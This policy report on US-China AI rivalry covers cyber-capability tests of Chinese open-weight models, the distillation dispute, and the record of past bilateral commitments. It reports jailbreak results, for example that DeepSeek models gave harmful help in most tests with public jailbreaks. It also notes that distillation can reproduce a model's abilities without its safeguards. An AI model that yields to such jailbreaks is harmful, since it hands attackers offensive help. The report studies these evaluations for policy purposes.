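Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in tests of multi-step attacks on three new simulated computer networks with stronger defences, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the restrictions on Mythos 5 kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months.

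*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking while keeping its general coding skills. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the exercises used to improve it. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have met that aim, because stronger American models existed by then. But a model that is very good at writing software can apparently become good at breaking it too, even without much training on hacking.

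Five months can be very useful if defenders use them well. Banks can repair their software before criminals get an equally strong model, and a longer American lead would give them more time. This is the best safety argument for chip controls, and it doesn't depend on China agreeing to anything. The argument is weaker for biological weapons because it takes years to build up vaccine stocks or get every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, whereas a software company can issue a fix within days.

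American companies also publish model weights. The Trump administration encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan, and the United States does not restrict them. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, safeguards on closed models would stay effective for longer, but an American open-weight model could still make them ineffective.

Beijing has also begun to treat dangerous AI tools as an export problem. In October 2026, it proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to create or alter malware, and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials apply the final rules to open-weight models with strong hacking capabilities, they will have to decide whether publishing such a model counts as exporting it.

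### What tests of Chinese models have found

CAISI, the American testing body, has examined a series of Chinese models to measure what they can do and how easily a user can get harmful help from them. Testers often use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards.

CAISI first studied DeepSeek in 2025. It ran the weights of three DeepSeek models on its own computers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (TechRepublic, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). For DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI chose its main benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick ones that favoured American models. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested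 the same model's safeguards independently of the government. In July, CAISI and the AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Ability | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity | Gave harmful help in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks, against 5–12% for American models |
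| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind overall | Low-skill attackers got past them 98–100% of the time |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking | Allowed help with developing attacks, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 32% on a test of developing attacks, against an average of 76% for top American models | Not part of the score |

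The Kimi K3 score comes from ExploitBench, which grades a model on 16 abilities, from reaching vulnerable code to making a target run the attacker's code. Kimi K3 managed that last step in none of 41 tasks involving the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best models in the comparison managed it in 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but this didn't show how reliably it could do so again. By December its successor was matching Mythos 5 on the institute's networks. Because the two sets of tests differ, they don't directly measure Moonshot's progress, but a reassuring result from July was clearly poor evidence about November's models.

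Safeguards also differ among Chinese models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, warns that resistance to jailbreaks does not stop someone who runs the model on their own machines. Good safeguards still protect the many people who use these models through a company's app.

Chinese developers describe their models more favourably. In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 as competitive with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some tests missing from that report, including a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private, according to NIST. Moonshot defends publishing weights by arguing that open models help more organisations inspect and protect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

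A Chinese company also has good reasons to distrust the tester. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls. It also gives Chinese models a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely their answers agree with Communist Party talking points. Censorship is worth measuring, but it has little to do with whether a model helps someone make a weapon. In the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on closed American models, which is fair for comparing raw ability but doesn't show which model is safer for the public to use.

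China has its own testing programme. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026 and planned to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If the academy and CAISI each tested the same American and Chinese models, it would be easier to tell whether a dispute was about methods or politics.

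### The distillation dispute

American companies say their Chinese rivals copy their models' abilities on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He described an internal platform that distilled American models and switched between means of access to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly, against the American companies' terms of service.

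Distillation is common, but nobody has proven how much of any Chinese model's ability came from an American one. An outsider would need Anthropic's account records or Moonshot's training data to check Kratsios's claim. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it within days, and Moonshot was showing Kimi K3 in Shanghai by 17 July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but probably not throughout.

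The Decoder points to some circumstantial evidence. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Fable's safeguards would have left few answers on hacking to copy. But Kimi K3 could also have shown this pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into training it on hacking.

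One anonymous source told The Business Times that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If so, Zhipu had been relying on other companies' models to build its own. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes distillation and access to American chips as tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

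Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's accusations, and Zhipu did not immediately respond about its delay. DeepSeek answered an earlier charge more fully in 2025, when its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. The company said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though web pages in its training data contained some text that those models had written. China's government repeats its general complaint that the concept of national security is being overstretched.

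The dispute matters for safety because distillation shortens the time before similar capabilities are available without guardrails. A Chinese laboratory can train a new model on a closed model's answers without copying its safeguards, then publish the new model's weights. Blocking bulk copying of answers may therefore improve safety more than a further cut in chip sales, with less diplomatic friction, because American companies can do it themselves without a new export rule.

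### Bargaining from strength or comparing notes

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest case for using the lead as leverage. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, he argues that an effective safety agreement is out of reach for now because China thinks it can catch up and so won't accept real limits, and because nobody could verify its compliance. He recommends limiting talks to safety while putting "maximum pressure" on China's access to chips, whether bought legally, smuggled or rented. He thinks much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

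McGuire expects this to change China's calculation. If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap and feared American AI, it might accept limits on its own models in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. China would have "little leverage" in negotiations. Some readers take this as a proposal to constrain China more than the United States. McGuire never says so outright, but China would probably end up with the tighter limits because its negotiating position would be weaker.

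MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They think it is a mistake to treat the dialogue as a negotiation. Under their proposal, neither government would have to give something up in return for what it learned. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example to follow, because each side already wanted that control for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel".

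The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Both would keep export controls off the agenda of the safety talks, and McGuire doesn't expect an agreement soon. But MacCarthy and Schonander make McGuire's position sound neater than it is. They quote his phrases about constraints on China and on the United States as parts of a single goal, although he wrote them in separate passages. One is about why China resists agreements, and the other is about how a wider gap might change its mind.

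Their real disagreement is about whether safety requires limits that a government wouldn't adopt by itself. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data, and Beijing's draft controls on malware tools, show that Chinese companies and officials will take some precautions without an American concession. But separate precautions can't easily solve the problem if each country is going faster than it would like because the other might get ahead. Each then needs some assurance that the other will slow down too, which exchanging test methods doesn't provide.

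McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects that superior American AI would later let Washington detect cheating. He doesn't explain how. If the method is to break into Chinese laboratories, Beijing will see the American lead as a threat and may hide its work more carefully.

Economic pressure also has a poor record with China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that pressure can't make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so the demand has to be small enough for the other side to accept. Limits on frontier AI may be too large a demand, because Chinese leaders closely connect technological weakness with foreign domination. A shared threshold for reporting incidents would be much easier to accept.

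American leaders would also have to want the bargain. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI companies because rivals could catch up. Trump has reached a similar conclusion because the United States is ahead. If the United States refuses limits both when its lead is small, because China might pass it, and when its lead is large, because it doesn't need them, McGuire's leverage would never produce an agreement.

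### What would decide between them

Washington has now closed, at least on paper, one of the biggest loopholes McGuire complained about, so 2027 should provide better evidence than anyone had when he wrote. A good first measure is the AI Security Institute's estimate of the gap in hacking ability. If the rule on rented computing works, that gap should widen from the current range of four to seven months towards a year as Chinese companies release the last of the models they trained before the rule. If it stays at about five months, the controls are giving defenders little extra time, whatever their effect on Chinese companies' costs.

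A wider gap would support the case for controls, but McGuire's claim about bargaining also requires China to become more willing to accept specific limits as it falls further behind. The critics expect China to use the AI dialogue to complain about chips, or to stop attending. Chinese officials' conduct in the first few rounds after the November rule would help show who is right, especially if they agreed to define an incident or share test results without asking for chips in return.

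The case for parallel action depends more on what happens inside China. It would be much stronger if Beijing adopted its draft controls on hacking tools and applied them to open-weight models, or if Moonshot withheld the weights of a model that failed a safety test. If Chinese companies instead kept publishing whatever they could build, self-interest would seem too weak a basis for safety.

Washington could judge how long its leverage is likely to last by tracking how many chips Huawei makes. If Huawei solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory and made several times as many, Washington would have to bargain soon or lose the chance to do so with that leverage.

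The same test applies to the United States. With a lead of 18 months, an American president could safely offer a modest limit on American models in exchange for one on Chinese models. If the president made no offer, the controls might still give defenders more time, but Beijing would have little reason to expect that it would ever get anything in return for accepting limits.

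## Have the two countries kept past technology commitments?

A deal to limit AI models would work only if each government expected the other to keep it. American officials complain that China signs agreements and doesn't keep them. Chinese officials and writers complain that the United States changes the terms after signing, or whenever a new president takes office. Both complaints have some basis, but there are also promises that both governments kept.

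### The two complaints

The American complaint is largely about timing. China benefits as soon as it signs, usually by avoiding a sanction or tariff, but its own obligations fall due over the following months. Meeting them often depends on licensing offices that outsiders can't inspect, so an official can hold up an export licence without announcing a breach. In 2025, China made promises on rare earths and farm purchases in the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea. *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) has a chapter titled "The Busan Façade". On 6 November 2026, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China must carry out those promises immediately, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

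The Chinese side complains that Washington settles one restriction and then adds another. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists new or proposed American curbs on technology, outbound investment and biotechnology during the truce. Chinese experts quoted in the article want Washington to stop using such curbs as leverage.

A change of president can also end an arrangement that neither country has broken. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI did not continue after the transition from Biden to Trump, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which mainly blames the talks' lack of technical expertise and authority.

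Chinese officials also cite agreements that the United States has left. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), China's foreign ministry listed the Paris climate agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia, among others. The treaty is a much weaker example, because Washington said Russia had broken it first. The United States left the Paris agreement under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump. Leaving by the agreed procedure doesn't violate an agreement, but a partner that wants a ten-year commitment still has to plan for the possibility.

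### Commercial hacking, 2015

In September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The promise didn't cover ordinary espionage, so either country could still hack the other's defence ministry without breaking it. The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up two working groups and a hotline.

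The best-known measurement came from FireEye, an American security company. It studied 182 compromises of US targets by 72 Chinese groups since early 2013, according to Lawfare. Intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016 (China Digital Times, 2016).

Some break-ins continued. FireEye found that Chinese hackers had entered at least two American companies in 2016 and installed "back doors" for later use, but it saw no evidence that they had taken data. Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military or political secrets, which the agreement allowed, according to Carrier Management (2016). In Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), FireEye's Laura Galante described hackers packaging data, which they normally do just before stealing it, but said her team observed no theft in 2015 or 2016.

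It is harder to tell how much of the decline was due to the agreement. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement was announced, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. That was around the time the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. FireEye's Kevin Mandia also gave some credit to a US threat of sanctions made shortly before the agreement, NDTV reported.

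Another explanation is that Xi already wanted less of this hacking. He was centralising control of the armed forces and fighting corruption, and some hackers were using state resources without permission. A second Lawfare article argues that Washington helped Xi curb the hacking by exposing these hackers.

Sceptics doubted that the fall was as large as it looked. One told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The hackers may also have become better at hiding, or moved to other targets. According to another Council on Foreign Relations article, the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. In June 2016, an Obama administration official still wouldn't say that China was fully complying.

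The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long campaign that stole data from technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war. China probably kept most of its promise for a year or two, better than many Americans expected in 2015 but short of what Obama hoped for.

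The 2015 promise could also apply to AI, though its wording fits badly. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and China called the charge "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Knowing about a campaign doesn't amount to "knowingly supporting" it, and collecting a chatbot's answers through false accounts isn't clearly theft of intellectual property. A Chinese official could therefore deny that China had broken the promise even if every American allegation were true.

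### The purchases of 2020 and 2021

In January 2020 China signed the Phase One trade deal, promising to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. That brought the total target to $502.4 billion. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57%, according to Project Syndicate's *Bury the US-China Trade Agreement*. Repeating its 2017 purchases for two years would have come to about $302 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

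Farm goods did better, reaching 83% of their target, according to Mullen, in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’*.

China has a reasonable excuse, because the pandemic began just as the deal took effect. The target was also unrealistic. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who kept the most widely cited tally of the purchases, told Fortune (2020) that $200 billion had been "a bit too aspirational" from the start. His final assessment, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022), advises governments not to make deals that an unexpected event can make impossible to keep.

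According to Project Syndicate, China could have met the target only by directing its companies to buy American products, the sort of state control that was one of the main American complaints about China's economy.

The United States left most of its tariffs on Chinese goods in place, and China kept its retaliatory tariffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China* (2022). Washington hadn't promised to remove most of its tariffs, so keeping them wasn't a breach. But it meant Chinese exporters gained little from the deal and Beijing had less to lose by missing its purchase target. The deal allowed the United States to respond to violations with new tariffs, but neither Trump nor Biden did so over the missing purchases.

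### The truces of 2025

The first truce of 2025 was in trouble within three weeks. In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to lift its recent countermeasures. The day after the announcement, the United States warned companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips. It later restricted sales of chip-design software to China. American officials said China was still holding back rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. Trump said China had "totally violated" the agreement, and China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had "seriously undermined" it. Negotiators restored the truce in London in June.

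A second round of escalation began in September, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the "affiliates rule". It extended export restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, which would have covered thousands more Chinese firms. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*. Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff.

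At Busan on 30 October, each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. Both publicly confirmed the suspensions, according to Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025). China also agreed to issue general rare-earth export licences, which let a supplier make many shipments without applying each time.

Both countries extended their suspensions beyond the first year. The American one was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China extended its suspension to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also kept its export controls on 16 American entities suspended, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension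 of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Ma lists further extensions on both sides, including the suspension of port fees and 178 American tariff exemptions.

On paper, then, both governments had kept the central bargain. The dispute is about how many rare earths reached American buyers.

Evenett, a trade economist, compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. China exported 33.2 million kilogrammes of rare earth magnets, about a quarter more than average. The European Union and Japan both received more magnets than usual, but the United States received 9% less than its average. American imports of mixed and alloyed rare earth metals from China were 60% below average, and the United States imported no yttrium, also a rare earth metal, from China. Evenett suggests that China may have been belatedly punishing the United States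 for starting the trade war.

The customs data can't prove that. American companies may have ordered less, or China may have issued licences that buyers didn't use. Some of the zeros also mean little, because China had shipped no neodymium or dysprosium metal directly to the United States in at least one of the earlier years either. The yttrium figure is harder to dismiss, because at least 1,000 kilogrammes had arrived in each earlier period.

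Later figures looked worse for American buyers. In August 2026 China exported 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). In November, Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS found that American rare earth imports were nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). They also found that the controls hit Japan especially hard, while Evenett found Japanese magnet imports 50% above average. The findings may be compatible, since Evenett's study covered only the first six months and left out rare earth oxides and compounds.

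Whether low shipments break the agreement depends on which government's account of it one uses. The White House said the general licences would in effect remove the controls China imposed in April 2025. China's commerce ministry promised only to suspend the rules announced on 9 October. The April controls therefore remained in law, and Chinese officials can refuse a licence under them without breaking the deal as Beijing describes it. The two governments have since also given conflicting accounts of what they agreed on military AI.

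China's record on farm purchases is also mixed. In September 2026 Bessent said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The White House said in May that Beijing had agreed to buy $17 billion of those other products a year. China's commerce ministry said in November that it was open to buying more, but only if both countries carried out tariff cuts they were still negotiating.

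Greer said on 20 November that the United States was complying with the truce, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). The affiliates rule was still suspended. But on 15 November, six days after that extension took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced its new rule on rented computing abroad. The new rule didn't bring back the old one, so Greer had a good legal case. A Chinese negotiator could still reasonably doubt the value of a suspension if Washington can issue a different restriction the following week.

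The tariff terms are also unstable because a US president who wants to keep a deal may still have to rebuild it after losing in court. Ma reports that, according to Chinese tariff officials, the United States plans to replace tariffs ruled invalid with new ones under a different law. Beijing says it will adjust its own tariffs in response.

The Shenzhen summit ended without any change in tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). By 20 November the two governments hadn't agreed to extend the truce beyond 10 January, and Greer wanted more rare earths before Washington would consider an extension.

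### Hotlines in a crisis

China and the United States have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998. In May 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident. Lim and Kok note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts afterward.

American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts during crises. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry refused the call and later said the American attack had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

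The ministry's explanation shows that the problem is mostly political, because China had a working phone and chose not to answer it. A Chinese official may not want to speak before the top leadership has settled on a position, and taking a friendly call from Washington can look weak when the public is angry. Chinese officials have also long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, when Beijing would rather they stayed away.

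Calls arranged in advance have worked better. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States wasn't about to attack. Li took both calls, but nobody had died in either case, and he had good reason to want to hear the message.

### What companies did with their pledges

Companies' promises matter as well as governments', because companies build the models. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, nearly all American, signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights.

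Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company with excellent security could get a zero if it hasn't described that security publicly. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a pledge that outsiders can't check gives a foreign government little reassurance, whether the company making it is American or Chinese.

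There appears to be no comparable study of the 17 Chinese companies that signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The nearest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, which gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The index graded general safety practices, and many of its questions depended on what companies published. The institute cautioned that publishing safety policies is less common in Chinese business culture, and that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them.

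At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu promised to publish a framework for severe risks before a summit in Paris the following February. It missed the deadline, as did some other signatories. This is weak evidence about Chinese companies in general, but it is one of the few cases in which a Chinese AI developer made a specific promise with a deadline to a foreign audience.

### Which promises last?

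One plausible theory is that commitments last when they are narrow, easy to observe and in both sides' interests. The table compares the main cases.

| Commitment | Could outsiders check it? | Did both sides want it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commercial hacking (2015) | Partly, through security companies | Probably, for a while | Theft fell, then returned by 2018 |
| Phase One purchases (2020) | Yes, in trade figures | China had little to gain from meeting the full target | 57% of the target |
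| Suspension of the two export rules (2025) | Yes, in official notices | Yes | Kept for a year, then extended for two months |
| Rare earth licences (2025) | Partly, in customs data | China may gain leverage by holding back | Supplies to the US remained low |
| Soybean purchases (2025) | Yes | Mostly | On track in September 2026, according to Bessent |
| Crisis hotlines | The caller knows at once | Yes when calm, less so in a crisis | Often unanswered at first |
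| White House company pledges (2023) | Only what companies publish | It depends on the cost | A little over half of the available points |

Shared interest seems to matter most in whether the two countries keep their commitments. It helps if compliance is easy to observe, but that doesn't make either country comply. Anyone with trade statistics could follow China's Phase One purchases month by month, and China still missed the target by more than $200 billion. The statistics only settled the argument over whether China had met it.

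The hotlines don't fit the theory well. A hotline is narrow and cheap, and both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental war. Both governments want the line when they sign the agreement, but a government that is furious or embarrassed may prefer not to answer when the other calls. This is the most worrying precedent for the AI incident channel, because if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, using the channel would require Beijing to report a Chinese failure to a rival.

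Chinese hacking was already falling when Obama and Xi announced the 2015 agreement, so the agreement may have recorded a change that Beijing had decided on for its own reasons. If so, the promise itself did less to reduce the hacking, though it still gave Washington a standard to hold China to later.

Penalties also help explain why some commitments held better than others. In 2015 China faced a credible threat of sanctions. Since Busan, each government has been able to reinstate its own rule quickly if the other reinstates its rule. There was no comparable pressure over the Phase One purchases. A promise to limit AI would probably last longer if each side had something specific to withdraw when the other cheated.

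All this rests on a handful of cases. When a promise has lasted, people can also easily conclude afterwards that both sides must have wanted it. Judging the two sides' interests beforehand is a fairer test, and in 2015 few people expected China to cut back its commercial hacking as much as it did.

### Working together without trust

Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that safety work can begin while the two governments still distrust each other. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The essay appeared on 3 September, shortly before the two governments agreed on the incident channel.

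Xiao thinks distrust makes communication more necessary. If an AI system attacked a power grid by mistake, the victim's government might have little time to decide whether the attack was deliberate, and a distrustful government would be more likely to assume it was. Xiao would therefore start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later.

Under other proposals, the two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and have technical experts meet regularly to compare testing methods. Agreement might be easiest politically on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change, but it would do little to control frontier models.

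Xiao's essay claims slightly less than its title suggests. Xiao concedes that progress in official talks probably needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington ignored that advice in November. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that both countries admit they share vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was less optimistic, saying in the same article that real substance will come only after the two sides build trust. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought an alert system was easily achievable but questioned whether anyone would use it well. He also noted that it left out private companies.

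The record supports Xiao's general point. The two governments suspended their export rules in 2025 at a time of deep distrust, and the 2015 agreement followed years of hacking accusations. The record gives much less support to Xiao's choice of emergency contacts as the first step, because that kind of arrangement failed in 1999, 2001 and 2023.

Sceptics also object that China could use talks to gain time. In 2015, the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the cyber agreement was a tactical move to avoid sanctions before a summit. Xiao's advice about avoiding new restrictions could have a similar effect. If the dialogue met every two months, Washington would rarely have a good moment to tighten its chip controls, and China would gain a partial freeze on them simply by attending.

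This is a good reason not to make concessions in exchange for meetings, but a weaker reason to refuse to meet, since Washington has kept adding restrictions while the talks go on. The 2015 case also suggests that a tactical promise can be useful. Even if China signed mainly to avoid sanctions, American companies probably lost fewer secrets for a year or two.

The second objection is that talks can be used to gather intelligence. A delegation that asks how the other side tests its models may learn what those models can do and where the other side's defences are weak. Some Americans see this as an advantage. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going". She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue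 serves US security interests*).

Chinese officials can read that too, and they will probably send delegates to the dialogue who listen well and are careful about what they reveal. The 2015 agreement largely avoided this difficulty because FireEye could look for stolen data on the victims' own networks, so neither government had to show the other how its hackers worked.

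## What an agreement could check without trust

A company's training of an AI model is much harder for outsiders to observe than the commercial hacking covered by the 2015 agreement. China and the United States could still make useful promises about AI, but each country would need either its own reason to keep them or a good chance of catching the other breaking them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that their dialogue requires mutual self-interest rather than trust.

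### Two versions of the race

Game theorists describe such problems with payoff tables. In the two tables below, each government chooses whether to limit its strongest models or to race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff, and higher is better. These numbers, and those in the examples of cheating that follow, are illustrative, not estimates.

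The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China limits | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China limits its models, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and only 3 by limiting its own. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by limiting. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they limited their models. A promise alone doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

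The second is an assurance game:

| | China limits | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US limits** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each government does best when both limit their models, so neither wants to break a promise that it expects the other to keep. But the agreement can still fail if either fears that the other will break it, because with these payoffs a government should limit its models only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

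Which game fits depends on the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a carelessly built system that helps terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, or that escapes control and does global damage. One country's caution does little good if the other is careless, so a government that takes this danger seriously would rather both held back. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if the main prize is military or commercial advantage. Trump's view that the race has no "second place" is close to this second case.

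In the assurance game, checks only have to show each government that the other is keeping its word, but in the prisoner's dilemma a government caught breaking its word must also face a penalty.

### How good the checks must be

Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss if caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly training a banned model and lose 40 if caught. The chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter it, because a quarter of 40 is 10. If the loss were 100, anything above 10% would be enough.

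The other government also has to impose the loss. If Beijing expected Washington to retaliate for only half of the violations it found, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50%.

If a government stood to gain 50 by breaking an agreement and lose 40 if caught, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. An official who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others would see a gain that no plausible tariff or chip ban could outweigh. Promises about testing or incident alerts are easier to enforce because a government gains less by breaking them.

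Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 5% of inspected cases involve cheating, and a check catches 90% of the cheating but wrongly flags 10% of honest conduct. In 1,000 cases, the check would catch 45 of the 50 that involve cheating and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, would be real. A government that retaliated after every alarm would punish honest conduct about two times in three.

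A second check of the same quality would help a lot, as long as its errors were independent of the first one's. It would flag about 40 of the 45 remaining cheats and about 10 of the 95 remaining honest cases, so roughly 81% of the cases that both checks flagged would be cheats.

The two governments would therefore have to agree, before the first alarm, on how to respond to one. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in earlier arms-control agreements. Inspectors could then look harder at the suspicious site or team, and ask for more intrusive access if they still had doubts. In an extreme case, they could demand that the other side switch off some of its AI computers during the investigation. The report also suggests partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a government can't hide one large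 violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

### Six commitments and what they would expose

The table ranks six possible commitments from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Commitment | What an observer could see | Who would look | Secrets at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release rules for open weights | Which models appear online, and how they do on agreed tests | Anyone with enough compute | Few, apart from the danger tests themselves |
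| Exchange of test methods | Whether a method works when the other side's engineers try it | Technical staff on both sides | Ways to break models, and which dangers worry each government |
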